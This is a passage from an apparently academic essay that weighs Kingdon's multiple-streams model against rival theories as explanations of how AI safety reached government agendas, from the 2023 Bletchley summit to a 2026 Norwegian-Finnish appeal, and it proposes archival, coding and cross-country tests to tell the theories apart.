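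| Expert networks | Prominent experts went public | Many of the experts worked there | Experts had designed it | While experts stay worried |
| Great-power interest | Both powers could gain and lose little | A close American ally | It bound neither power | Until a great power objects |
| Improving capabilities | Models became impressive | No clear reason | Should match the danger | Should grow with capabilities |

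The timing in 2023 doesn't help much in choosing among the models, because nearly all of them can include ChatGPT as a cause. The difference between the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May and Britain's announcement of its own AI summit in June is more informative. Multiple streams explains the difference by what Sunak wanted, and punctuated equilibrium explains it by the freedom of a new venue. Both could be right, since a politician looking for a role had good reason to prefer a meeting he could design himself.

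Expert networks are a serious rival to Kingdon's model in explaining why Britain hosted the summit. Britain had research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, Google DeepMind in London, and policy groups that had been briefing ministers for years. The United States had at least as many experts and more companies but didn't host, so expertise alone was not enough. Japan chaired the G7 and had political reasons to lead on AI, but it had fewer of these experts. The combination of expertise and political motive seems to have mattered, as Kingdon's theory of coupling would predict, but so would any view that big events have several causes.

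Great-power interest and multiple streams both explain why governments adopted weak measures. A realist can explain why nothing bound Washington or Beijing, but many harmless measures would have met that condition, including another set of ethics principles. Kingdon's model, with help from the research on experts, also explains why testing was the harmless measure available. Securitisation is the weakest explanation of what governments adopted.

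The fall in attention by 2025 is evidence against explaining its duration by improving capabilities or expert networks, and weaker evidence against explaining it by norms. Great-power interest looks like a strong explanation until 2026, when Norway, Finland and Barbados helped bring the subject back while the American president was playing it down. The great powers could block a treaty, but they could not stop smaller states from raising the issue.

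Multiple streams offers something sensible on all four points, and no rival does as well. That is less impressive than it sounds because the model can include its rivals' explanations. Cairney and Jones cite the political scientist Peter John, who called Kingdon's approach "synthetic" because it combines institutions, networks, social and economic change, choices and ideas. Better AI can go into the problem stream, expert networks into the policy stream and great-power rivalry into the politics stream. A theory this broad will usually match its rivals, but it is also harder to prove wrong. Punctuated equilibrium explains less of the case, but its claim that long-established forums would resist the new image could easily have been wrong.

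### Evidence that would separate them

British government papers from late 2022 to June 2023 would be the most useful evidence for choosing between these explanations. If officials were already considering model testing when Downing Street decided on a summit, the solution came first, as Kingdon often found. If the papers show that alarm about extinction came first, then the decision to hold a summit, then a search for something to announce, securitisation or a problem-led version of Kingdon would fit better. If they are mainly about Washington and Beijing, that would support the realist explanation. Britain normally opens its files after twenty years, so historians may have to wait until 2043, though memoirs and inquiries could reveal some of the evidence sooner.

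Researchers needn't wait that long to study image. They could repeat Schiff's coding on government documents from 2021 to 2026, adding a category for catastrophic risk and a second coder. Punctuated equilibrium predicts almost no change for years and then a jump, first in new venues and only later in old ones. Kingdon's softening up should appear as a slow increase before 2023, in specialists' reports if not in leaders' speeches. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues have a good record with this kind of measurement. They found that budget changes in the United States and seven other countries followed the same basic distribution, with mostly small adjustments and a few huge ones.

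A comparison of countries would test several theories. By November 2026, 32 states had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and about 160 had not. If AI capabilities drive concern, signatories should be the countries where people use AI most or where agents have caused incidents. If experts drive it, signatories should have more AI safety researchers. If Kingdon's model is right, signatories should be more likely to have a new leader or a forum to chair. If great-power interest explains the timing, signing should depend on a country's ties with Washington and Beijing. With only 32 signatories, the results would be rough, and many of these features occur together in rich democracies, but the comparison would probably rule out some of the explanations.

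Ideally, the people who judge whether a stream was ready would not know what happened next. That is hardly possible for Bletchley, but it would be for less familiar cases, such as attempts to put AI on the agenda of regional organisations in Africa or Latin America. A researcher could give coders the record up to a certain date and ask them to predict whether the issue rose on the agenda within a year. If they did no better than people who knew only the date of the latest famous AI release, the three streams would have added nothing to the prediction.
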